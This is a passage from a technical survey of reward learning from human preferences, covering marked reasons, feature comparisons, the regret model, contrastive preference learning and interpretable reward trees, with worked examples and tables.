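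The experiments measured scores in the ordinary games, so they don't show whether the marks removed any shortcuts. The marks probably didn't remove any in Pong, because the simulated trainer marked the ball and both paddles, the same three objects that misleading importance maps had highlighted. The algorithm therefore never blurred the opponent's paddle, and the agent could still use it to find the ball's height.

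Leaving the opponent unmarked might not have been enough either. A Gaussian blur spreads a paddle evenly, so the smear stays centred at the paddle's height. An agent that infers the height from the smear would still satisfy the invariance loss. Moving the paddle to a random height would be a better test, and Guan and colleagues suggest manipulating objects in this way as future work.

### Marking the moments that decided a preference

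When someone prefers one clip to another, the reward model has to infer which moments decided the choice. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) proposes letting people mark the decisive time steps in both clips. Karalus chose time steps rather than features because a robot's state can mix camera images with laser measurements, which are hard for people to interpret.

The marks affect the reward model through its sensitivity at each step. The algorithm calculates how much the predicted reward would change if each number in the state and action changed slightly. It averages these gradients over 16 copies with a little random noise, and adds up their absolute values to get the sensitivity $\xi_t$. The logistic function turns this into a predicted mark, $q_t = \sigma(\xi_t)$, which the algorithm compares with the person's mark $e_t$ (1 for a decisive step and 0 for any other):

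$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\sum_t \left[e_t \log q_t + (1-e_t)\log(1-q_t)\right]$$

The full loss adds this to the usual preference loss, together with a penalty on total sensitivity, because people usually mark only a few steps:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{mark}} + 0.23\,L_{\text{sparse}}$$

A sensitivity of 2, for example, gives a predicted mark of 0.88. That adds 0.13 to the mark loss if the person marked the step and 2.13 if they didn't. The reward model therefore learns a reward that varies at the marked moments and stays flat elsewhere.

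However, a step can be decisive even if the reward isn't sensitive there. If crossing a red light lowers the reward by 10 points at any speed and in any lane, changing the speed or lane at that step doesn't change the reward, although the step decides the preference. Training on the mark then teaches the model to vary the reward in ways the person never asked for. A marked step also doesn't show which feature mattered. When the car brakes in rush-hour traffic, the red light and the lit brake lamps appear in the same frames, and the model can fit the mark by becoming sensitive to either.

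Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots, with 700 comparisons and ten runs in each condition. Programs gave the feedback instead of people. One chose the clip with the higher true reward, and an attribution algorithm marked the steps that most influenced a trained policy. The average reward was higher with marks for all three robots, but the difference was clear only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Training eventually reached the same reward with or without marks, so the marks only made learning faster.

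The marks also helped in several tests with imperfect simulated judges and never made results significantly worse. These judges came from a benchmark for ordinary comparisons, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when people mark the wrong steps.

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) estimates which steps are important without asking people to identify them. It trains a model to predict what happens next and assigns more of the credit for a preference to the steps that carry the most weight in its predictions. In Montezuma's Revenge, these include the moment when the agent lines up for a jump. However, a step can be useful for prediction without being the reason for a preference.

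### Comparing examples feature by feature

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) asks people about features directly. In the main task, a person compares two mushrooms, first as a whole and then by colour, smell and other features. The reward model adds up a separate reward for each feature. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to both kinds of comparison and weights the two losses equally.

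In an invented driving example, the car in clip 1 stops at a red light and drives slowly, while the car in clip 2 crosses the red light and drives fast. Two reward functions differ in what they give for stopping and for speed:

| Reward function | Stops at red | Drives fast | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes speed | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dislikes speed | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both functions score clip 1 higher by 2 points, so both give an 88% probability that the person will prefer it. If the person does, the two functions fit that choice equally well. The person then compares the clips on speed alone and prefers the fast one. The first function gave this answer a probability of 73% and the second 27%, so this one feature comparison favours the first by 2.7 to 1.

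Peng and colleagues also ask people which features mattered to their choice, and assume that any features people leave out were irrelevant. If a person says they preferred clip 1 because the car stopped at the light, the algorithm swaps the speeds of the cars in the two clips. In the new pair, one car stops at the light but otherwise drives fast, and the other drives through it slowly. The algorithm records a preference for the car that stops, although the person never saw this pair. If mushrooms have six features and the person mentions only one, the algorithm can swap the other five in 31 combinations.

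This inference is wrong in the driving example, where the person likes speed but didn't mention it because the light mattered more. The fast car loses in the original pair and wins in the swapped pair. The reward that best fits both pairs doesn't depend on speed, which contradicts the person's answer about speed.

Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the two examples, because they cautiously assume that a feature irrelevant to one comparison may matter in others. However, their reward model has a single weight for each feature, so the swaps still pull that weight towards zero for every other comparison.

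With simulated users, combining feature comparisons with swaps required the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also beat ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted descriptions that real people had written for an earlier dataset into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online for the mushroom task and obtained similar results. The researchers gave these participants a reward function, taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, and asked them to answer accordingly rather than express their own tastes. The study shows that people can report reasons they have just been given, but not that they can identify their own. The task also involved only single choices, so it did not test whether a better reward model leads to a better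 policy over a sequence of actions.

### From the reward model to the policy

The methods of Karalus and of Peng and colleagues change the reward model, which affects the policy only through the reward. Suppose people's reasons correct the reward model perfectly, so that the reward depends on the traffic light and not the brake lamps. In rush-hour traffic, trees A and B still earn the same reward, so tree B keeps testing the brake lamps.

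The correction matters once training includes an empty road, where the corrected reward penalises tree B for crossing the red light and a reward based on brake lamps would not. Nobody has to compare new clips. EXPAND can correct a network during rush hour because it changes the values the policy uses to choose actions. But that changes only one agent, while a corrected reward model can be used to train many.

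EXPAND still works only on inputs and outputs. It can make the values independent of whatever the blur hides, but it doesn't determine how the network calculates them from the rest of the image.

### Ruling out other explanations

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding reasons to preference feedback removes a shortcut from a reward model. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick it up and always blue when the task is to place it in a bin. The test swaps the colours.

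The ReCouPLe method represents each clip as a list of numbers and each written reason as a direction in the same space. It splits the reward into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder. Suppose the reason is "the cube is larger", and the preferred clip leads by 1 point along that direction and by 3 points in the remainder, mostly because of colour. An ordinary reward model uses the total lead of 4, which already gives the preference a probability of 98%, so it has little left to learn. ReCouPLe predicts the preference from the part along the reason alone, which gives only 73% and leaves more to learn. Its strict version also penalises any difference between the clips in the remainder.

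The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct clip after the colour swap, when it had to handle these two tasks.

| Training | Pick up | Place in bin |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons and a separate score for the reason | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |

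A separate score for the reason barely helped, because the total reward could still depend on colour. Hwang and colleagues adapted this baseline from the method of Peng and colleagues but left out the swaps, which would have addressed the problem. Swapping the unmentioned colours produces a preference for a large blue cube over a small red one, which is the case in the pick-up test. The swaps would have been possible here because the robot's state listed each cube's colour and size. They would be much harder with camera images, where ReCouPLe also worked better than the other methods.

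The strict version suits these cubes because only size matters. When clips differ in several ways that people care about, penalising every other difference can remove real preferences, and the looser version did better in some of those tests. A program supplied all the reasons, and the method assumes they are reliable.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used 350 human comparisons of a simulated robot's routes, with people's reasons recorded as tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". The reward model has a second output that predicts the tags. The researchers also tried regularisation, a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, with and without the tags. In the table, the weight is the strength of the learned reward relative to the task's own reward. The last two columns show how often three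 annotators preferred the resulting policy in blind comparisons.

| Reward model trained with | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Regularisation | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Both | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons clearly improved on preferences alone, but regularisation without reasons did at least as well. Perhaps the additional loss helped mainly by keeping the reward model from overfitting, and the content of the tags mattered less. Training on randomly shuffled tags would be a simple way to check. The design also doesn't force the reward to depend on the stated reason, because the tags and the reward come from separate outputs of the same network.

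### Missing, misread and incomplete reasons

Real people don't always give a reason. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) analysed data from 40 online workers who compared clips of a robot moving among people. They asked half of the workers to explain each preference in writing, or to leave the box blank if they weren't sure why. These workers wrote something for 61% of their preferences. A missing reason does little harm, since the reward model can still learn from the preference.

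GPT-4 identified which of three features the explanations referred to: speed, distance to people or distance to the goal. A program then found the part of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and training raised or lowered the reward there. Measured against a human reader's judgments, GPT-4 identified the features with 86% accuracy. In about 12% of cases, it named a feature that the participant had not mentioned. Most errors fitted the general goal in GPT-4's instructions, which makes them hard to notice. The policy trained with explanations still earned more reward than the one trained without them, about 0.8 compared with 0.6.

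Incomplete reasons are a greater risk when a method treats whatever people leave out as irrelevant. Suppose two clips both show a car driving on. In the first, the light is green and the car ahead has its brake lights off. In the second, the light is red and the brake lights are on. A person prefers the first clip "because the light was green". A method that treats the brake lights as irrelevant could swap them between the clips and keep the preference. Driving on at a green light behind a braking car would then be preferred to crossing a red light behind a car that isn't braking. The person might well disagree, because the brake lights being off was part of what made it safe to go. They may not have mentioned this because people rarely mention what isn't happening.

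A program could show the person a few of the swapped pairs before learning from them. This would take one more comparison and would catch the mistake with the lamps. It wouldn't catch a wrong reason that the person sincerely believes, such as that a good Pong player should watch the opponent.

### What a reason costs

In the Enduro test, marking objects reduced the number of labels by 16%, but much of that reduction came from the object detector. Peng and colleagues found that people who compared mushrooms feature by feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared whole mushrooms. A third group compared features and also wrote descriptions, yet did not report significantly more difficulty or take significantly longer, which is strange because they had the most to do. With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real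 difference.

People may not need to explain every answer. In the pick-up task, giving ReCouPLe reasons for a quarter of the pairs, rather than all of them, lowered its accuracy after the colour swap only from 82% to 78%. With reasons for every pair, 200 comparisons per task gave 73%, while 2,000 comparisons without reasons gave 69%. At that rate, a comparison with a reason would be worthwhile even if it took ten times as long.

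That figure comes from an extreme case. Size and colour matched perfectly within each task, so more comparisons of the same kind could do little to separate them. On the bin task, 2,000 comparisons without reasons did slightly better than 200 with them. On Karalus's robots, which had no built-in shortcut, ordinary comparisons eventually caught up.

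## Judging decisions instead of results: the regret model of preferences

Explaining a preference takes time, and an ordinary comparison may already hold more information than most algorithms extract from it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who compare clips respond to the quality of the agent's decisions as well as to the reward it collects. If so, an algorithm that treats every answer as a judgement of reward misinterprets some answers.

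### Reward collected and return lost

Christiano and colleagues' reward model uses the total reward in each clip to predict which one people will prefer. Knox and colleagues call this total the partial return. It leaves out how much future reward the agent could expect at the start and end of the clip. Suppose an agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, although only the first brings the agent closer to the goal.

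Regret instead measures how much return the agent's decisions lose. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. The difference $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed:

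$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

| Step | Distance before the step | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Towards the goal | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | 5 | −5 | −7 | 2 |
| Away from the goal | 6 | −6 | −8 | 2 |

The two clips have regrets of 0 and 4. The regret model puts these into the same logistic formula as before:

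$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

The regret model gives a probability of 0.98 that people will prefer the agent that approaches the goal. The formula's sign is worth checking in other sources. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines regret as $Q^* - V^*$ but still favours the segment with less regret, which would assign the 0.98 probability to the agent that walks away.

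Similar ties are common. In chess or football, most clips from the middle of a game contain no reward, so a strong move and a blunder often have the same partial return.

### Lucky outcomes and missing information

The two models also account for luck differently. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 points with equal probability. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, and taking it has a regret of 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, and declining it has a regret of 0.5.

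Someone who always picks the clip with more reward ranks winning first, declining second and losing last whether the prize is 11 or 9, so their answers don't show whether the agent should gamble. Someone who always picks the clip with less regret prefers both gambling clips to the declining clip when the prize is 11, and prefers the declining clip to both when the prize is 9.

Even when luck plays no part, comparisons based on partial return also can't distinguish some tasks that require opposite behavior. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same total, so the predicted preference stays the same. But if the agent in the walking example earned 1 point per step instead of losing 1, its best policy would be to stay away from the goal forever. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often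 make every episode the same length, since a constant then adds equally to every policy's return.

The regret model provably avoids these problems. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, any reward function that fits the answers perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes that people judge by regret, which has to be tested experimentally.

### What people preferred in the delivery game

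Knox and colleagues recruited online workers to judge how a delivery van drove on a grid of 100 squares. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface, and some squares held a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. The workers learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

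They then measured how well each model predicted the answers, using cross-entropy loss on data not used for fitting. The last column shows this loss as the probability that a model typically gave to the answer people chose.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. In a separate analysis of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

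The regret model needed fewer preferences to learn good policies. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward function under each model and calculated its optimal policy. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With 181 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's average return was nearly always slightly higher. The experiment's design favored the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

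The van always moved where it was told, which limits what the experiment shows about decisions. When actions have certain results, the regret formula simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\text{reward collected} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

A person who considered only how much better or worse off the van was at the end than at the start would give exactly the same answers as a person who judged each turn. The data therefore show that people look beyond the reward in the clip, but not that they distinguish a good decision from a good position.

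The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed a game in which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was not, and the model did well even though this partly violated the assumption. But someone who is wrong about the best route would still mark good decisions as bad. *SP3O* (2026) similarly objects that evaluators must know the advantage or be able to estimate it. It proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people only need to understand what is likely to follow from the policy they are judging.

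*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains why algorithms built on partial return could work so well even if people judge by regret. In that case, such an algorithm learns the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward. In the walking example, that reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent trained on it still heads for the goal, and needs to look only one step ahead. This holds for the exact advantage, but errors in an estimate from limited data may change which policy is best.

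### From preferences to a policy without a reward model

Fitting a reward function under the regret model is slow because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward being learned. In principle, the algorithm has to solve the whole task again after each adjustment to the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick road, each policy would collect on average. The value of a policy under a new reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the best policy in the set gives an estimate of $V^*$. This works for a small grid with six features but would be hard to extend to a robot with a camera.

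Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to skip the reward function. Their method, CPL, uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The agent maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \alpha \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. The best policy for this objective doesn't always take the single best action. It takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. In this framework $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, so dividing by the sum gives

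$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}} = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms, $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$. The optimal advantage of an action is therefore proportional to the log-probability that the optimal policy takes it. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret model and train the policy directly on people's choices:

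$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+} + e^{S^-}}, \qquad S^{\pm} = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^{\pm}_t|s^{\pm}_t)$$

The plus sign marks the segment the person preferred. Training makes the actions in that segment more probable relative to those in the other, and needs no reward model, value function or trial runs.

In the walking example, suppose the policy steps towards the goal with probability 0.7 and away from it with probability 0.3 in every state. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1, $e^{S^+}$ is $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and $e^{S^-}$ is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The policy therefore implies a probability of 0.49/0.58, or 84%, that a person prefers the clip approaching the goal. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 0.17. Raising the probability of stepping towards the goal from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.01. The policy matches the regret model's original prediction of 98%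 when it steps towards the goal 88% of the time.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited preferences from people who follow the regret model. They also prove that, with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any policy $\pi$ is optimal in this framework if the reward for each action is $\alpha \log \pi(a|s)$.

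With limited data, very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose the walking agent can also stand still, which it does in neither clip. A policy that stands still 90% of the time, steps towards the goal 7% of the time and steps away 3% of the time has the same loss as one that steps towards the goal 70% of the time and away 30%, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two clips' probabilities. Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying $S^-$ by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.48 for the policy that always moves and 1.96 for the one that mostly stands still. The change favours policies that choose actions seen in the recordings.

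### How well CPL worked

The main experiments used six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The clips were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The researchers simulated the preferences instead of collecting them from people, using regret estimates from a policy trained to 100% success. The preferences therefore matched CPL's main assumption.

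When the policy received numerical measurements of the scene, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than the other methods that learned from the same recordings. The strongest competitor, P-IQL, first fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it. With camera images and one comparison for every two clips, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL.

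Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on an earlier set of human preferences about two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. The set had 100 preferences for each dataset that included expert behaviour and 500 for each of the others. Preference Transformer is a reward model that gives some steps more weight than others.

| Method | Walker, with expert data | Walker, replay data | Hopper, with expert data | Hopper, replay data |
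|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL was far ahead on one dataset and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues learned that a single person had labelled the data by rules planned in advance, and suggest that these labels may not have followed regret. Because there were so few preferences, they also had to train a separate network to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer and use it to label many more pairs, so the results depend partly on that network.

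Later papers keep the regret model but modify CPL. CPL treats every clip as if the optimal policy had produced it, which *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) identifies as a source of error. When two clips turn out differently because a weaker policy produced one of them, CPL can wrongly attribute the difference to chance. The paper proposes accounting for the policy behind each clip and comparing its return with the optimal return. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of CPL that also penalises the policy for deviating from a reference policy.

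Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a common way to fine-tune language models on comparisons, is a special case of contrastive preference learning (CPL) in which the two segments being compared are each one step long and start in the same state. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar training rule from regret and accounts for the policy that produced each response.

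### Teaching people to judge by regret

Researchers could train people or ask them a different question so that their answers fit the preference model, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game and real participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the reward values, then tried to influence how people turned those values into preferences. The last column shows whether the answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's.

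| Intervention | Intended model | People in the group | Significant shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number beside each clip | Partial return | 39 | Yes |
| Show the number beside each clip | Regret | 43 | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | Partial return | 10 | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | Regret | 10 | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes |
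| Train them, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 | No |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, but small |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | No |

Showing people the regret values isn't practical, because calculating them requires the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn. Training people is practical, but in the new game, which involved flying a spaceship to Earth, those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the model than those trained on partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the effort of calculating regret. Training on regret also had less room to improve the fit, because the control group's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on partial return fitted the partial return model.

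Training people to follow partial return in the original game made the learned reward functions worse, even though their preferences fitted the model better. The researchers attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out, so training people to follow a preference model helps only if the preferences it produces are informative.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The change had no significant effect, although the new wording seems to ask for exactly what the regret model needs. They then added tunnels that moved the van to a random location, so that a good decision could turn out badly and regret differed from the change in the van's prospects. The decision-making question still had no significant effect. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did move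 people's preferences towards the regret model, although the researchers had meant it to make people consider where the van ended up. This result may be chance, since each group had ten people, but it shows how hard it is to predict a question's effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they wanted to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. Their design can't show whether the training would leave people's own goals unchanged, because the researchers supplied the goals. A person with their own idea of good driving might change it after an hour of calculating regret.

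### Ratings that change while people watch

People's ratings of an action in a given state seem to depend on when they watch it, although the action's regret does not. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed an existing dataset in which 50 people watched agents learn three games and rated them continuously on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person rated five minutes of a bowling game and ten minutes each of a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek.

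Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place similar short clips near each other on a map. Most people had given neighbouring clips very different ratings. Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips from one person's session, recorded at least 100 time steps apart, and found that their ratings were very different. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to pursue the goal.

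This evidence is visual, with no statistic for how inconsistent the ratings were. Each clip also has only three frames, so it may leave out something the person remembers, such as whether the agent has already searched that corner. Some ratings that look inconsistent could therefore be sensible judgements of different situations.

People may instead rate an action against what the agent usually does. Ji and Chen mention an earlier method, COACH, that treats ratings as estimates of advantage. An action with an expected return of 40 is better than usual while the agent averages 30, but worse than usual once it averages 60. A person could then lower their rating even though what they want hasn't changed. Regret avoids this by comparing the action with optimal behaviour, but a person watching a beginner may not make that comparison.

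Pref-GUIDE reduces the problem by comparing ratings only within short periods. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, it marks the higher-rated clip as preferred, or records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. For example, ratings of 0.60 and 0.45 produce a preference, while ratings of 0.60 and 0.55 produce a tie. If the person becomes stricter a few minutes later and rates everything 0.5 lower, the preference stays the same. A reward model trained on these pairs guides the agent after the person has left.

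For the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than a model trained to predict the ratings themselves. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen therefore trained a reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on every pair. Voting gave the best results in both groups, and in two games it beat a reward designed by experts. But voting treats disagreement between people as noise, which would be wrong if they wanted different things from the agent.

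### The same action for different reasons

Feedback on decisions can correct faults in a policy that feedback on rewards would leave in place. If a car drives through a red light and happens not to hit anything, it receives no penalty from a reward that only penalises collisions. Under the regret model, with the same reward, the decision is still judged worse because it risked a collision. Feedback from a person who judges this way can make the policy more likely to brake at the red light, even though driving on turned out well in the clip.

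But the feedback is still about which action the policy takes in a state. CPL's loss contains only the probabilities of the recorded actions in the recorded states. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to those actions have the same loss, with or without $\lambda$, even if they compute the probabilities from different features. Trees A and B therefore remain tied in rush-hour traffic, even if people are asked which car shows better decision-making.

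CPL could train a readable policy, since computing the loss requires only a probability for each action. The Overcooked trees would be suitable because their leaves hold probabilities. A tree with one fixed action per leaf would not work because it gives every other action a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite if a preferred clip contains one of those actions. Rush-hour comparisons alone would not determine whether the trained tree tests the traffic light or the brake lamps, but people could read the tree to find out.

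## Making the reward readable: reward trees learned from comparisons

A readable tree can also represent the reward function instead of the policy. People who read it learn what training encourages, but not how the resulting policy picks its actions. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) learns such trees from comparisons of behaviour. The tests in a reward tree can concern the state or the action, and each leaf holds the reward the agent earns for every time step it spends there. People still give outcome feedback, but they can inspect the criteria the algorithm inferred from their answers, and could correct them before anyone trains a policy.

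### From comparisons to a tree

People watch two complete episodes side by side and rate on a scale from 0 to 10 which is better and how clearly. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Turn the ratings into an estimated return for each episode. A rating becomes a probability $y_{ij}$, between 0.1 and 0.9, that episode $i$ is better than episode $j$. The inverse of the normal distribution turns this into a difference in return, $\Phi^{-1}(y_{ij})$. Least squares finds the returns $\mu_i$ that best fit all the differences.
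2. Share each return equally among the episode's $T$ time steps.
3. Give each leaf the average share of the steps that fall into it. If episode $i$ spends $N_{xi}$ steps in leaf $x$, the reward there is

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i N_{xi}\,\mu_i/T}{\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

4. Grow the tree to at most 100 leaves. Each new test is the one that best separates steps with high shares from steps with low ones.
5. Prune the tree back one test at a time, and keep the size with the lowest error in predicting the ratings, plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf.
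6. Choose new pairs of episodes to show, and repeat.

The conversion in step 1 follows Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons, which uses the normal distribution where the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function. Bewley and Lecue tried Bradley–Terry first but found that a single mistaken answer could dramatically reorder the estimates.

The algorithm chooses pairs of episodes for comparison using the uncertainty in each leaf's reward, which is high when steps from good and bad episodes fall into the same leaf. It adds two standard deviations to each episode's estimated return and selects pairs with high totals more often. An episode with an estimated return of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a total of 1.1, which puts it ahead of one with 0.8 and 0.1, whose total is 1.0. This focuses the comparisons on episodes that the tree may be overrating.

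### A tree with three leaves

In this invented example, a person wants a small robot car to reach a goal and compares three episodes of ten steps each. In episode A the car drives straight to the goal, in B it reaches the goal briefly and then veers off, and in C it turns away at once. The person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a difference in return of 1.28. No three returns can all be 1.28 apart, so the least-squares fit gives returns of 0.85, 0 and −0.85.

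The tree can test whether the car is near the goal, or whether it is in the corridor straight ahead of the starting point.

| Car | Estimated return | Steps in corridor, near goal | Steps in corridor, far from goal | Steps outside corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The corridor test reduces the squared error almost three times as much as the goal test, so the tree tests the corridor first, although the person cared only about the goal. Adding the goal test inside the corridor gives three leaves:

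| Leaf | Calculation | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Outside corridor | (5 × 0 − 10 × 0.085) / 15 | −0.057 |
| In corridor, near goal | (5 × 0.085 + 2 × 0) / 7 | 0.061 |
| In corridor, far from goal | (5 × 0.085 + 3 × 0) / 8 | 0.053 |

A car that parks in the corridor far from the goal would earn 0.53 in ten steps, almost as much as the 0.57 that car A earns for reaching it. Pruning could make this worse, because the corridor test alone already ranks the three episodes correctly.

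The fault comes from dividing each episode's return equally among its time steps, which credits everything a successful car did along the way. Asking for more comparisons can correct this, but only if the agent learns while people are still answering. If an agent trained on this reward parks in the corridor, the algorithm is likely to show that episode to the person because its estimated return is high, and the person can then rank it lower.

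### Four tasks with simulated and human judges

Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on four tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze from lava to food, and driving a robot car around obstacles to a goal. Each experiment used 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour's work for one person. In the first experiments, the episodes came from an agent trained on the task's own reward, and a program chose the episode in each pair that had earned more of that reward. Policies trained on the resulting trees matched that agent on the pendulum and car tasks and scored slightly lower on the other two.

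The researchers then recruited 62 people with varied expertise, who each rated ten pairs per task. On the pendulum and the lander, policies trained on their answers scored only slightly lower than those trained on the program's answers. The policies for the maze and the car failed. In the maze, the highest reward covered the whole upper third of the map, so the agent had no reason to continue to the food. Most recorded agents that reached that area had gone on to eat, and equal sharing couldn't show that the last part of the route was necessary. The survey software updated the tree only once, after collecting all the answers, so the human experiment did not test the algorithm's choice of questions.

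None of the trees learned from people contained a test on an action. Bewley and Lecue suggest that people may judge states more than actions, although states may simply have predicted the ratings better.

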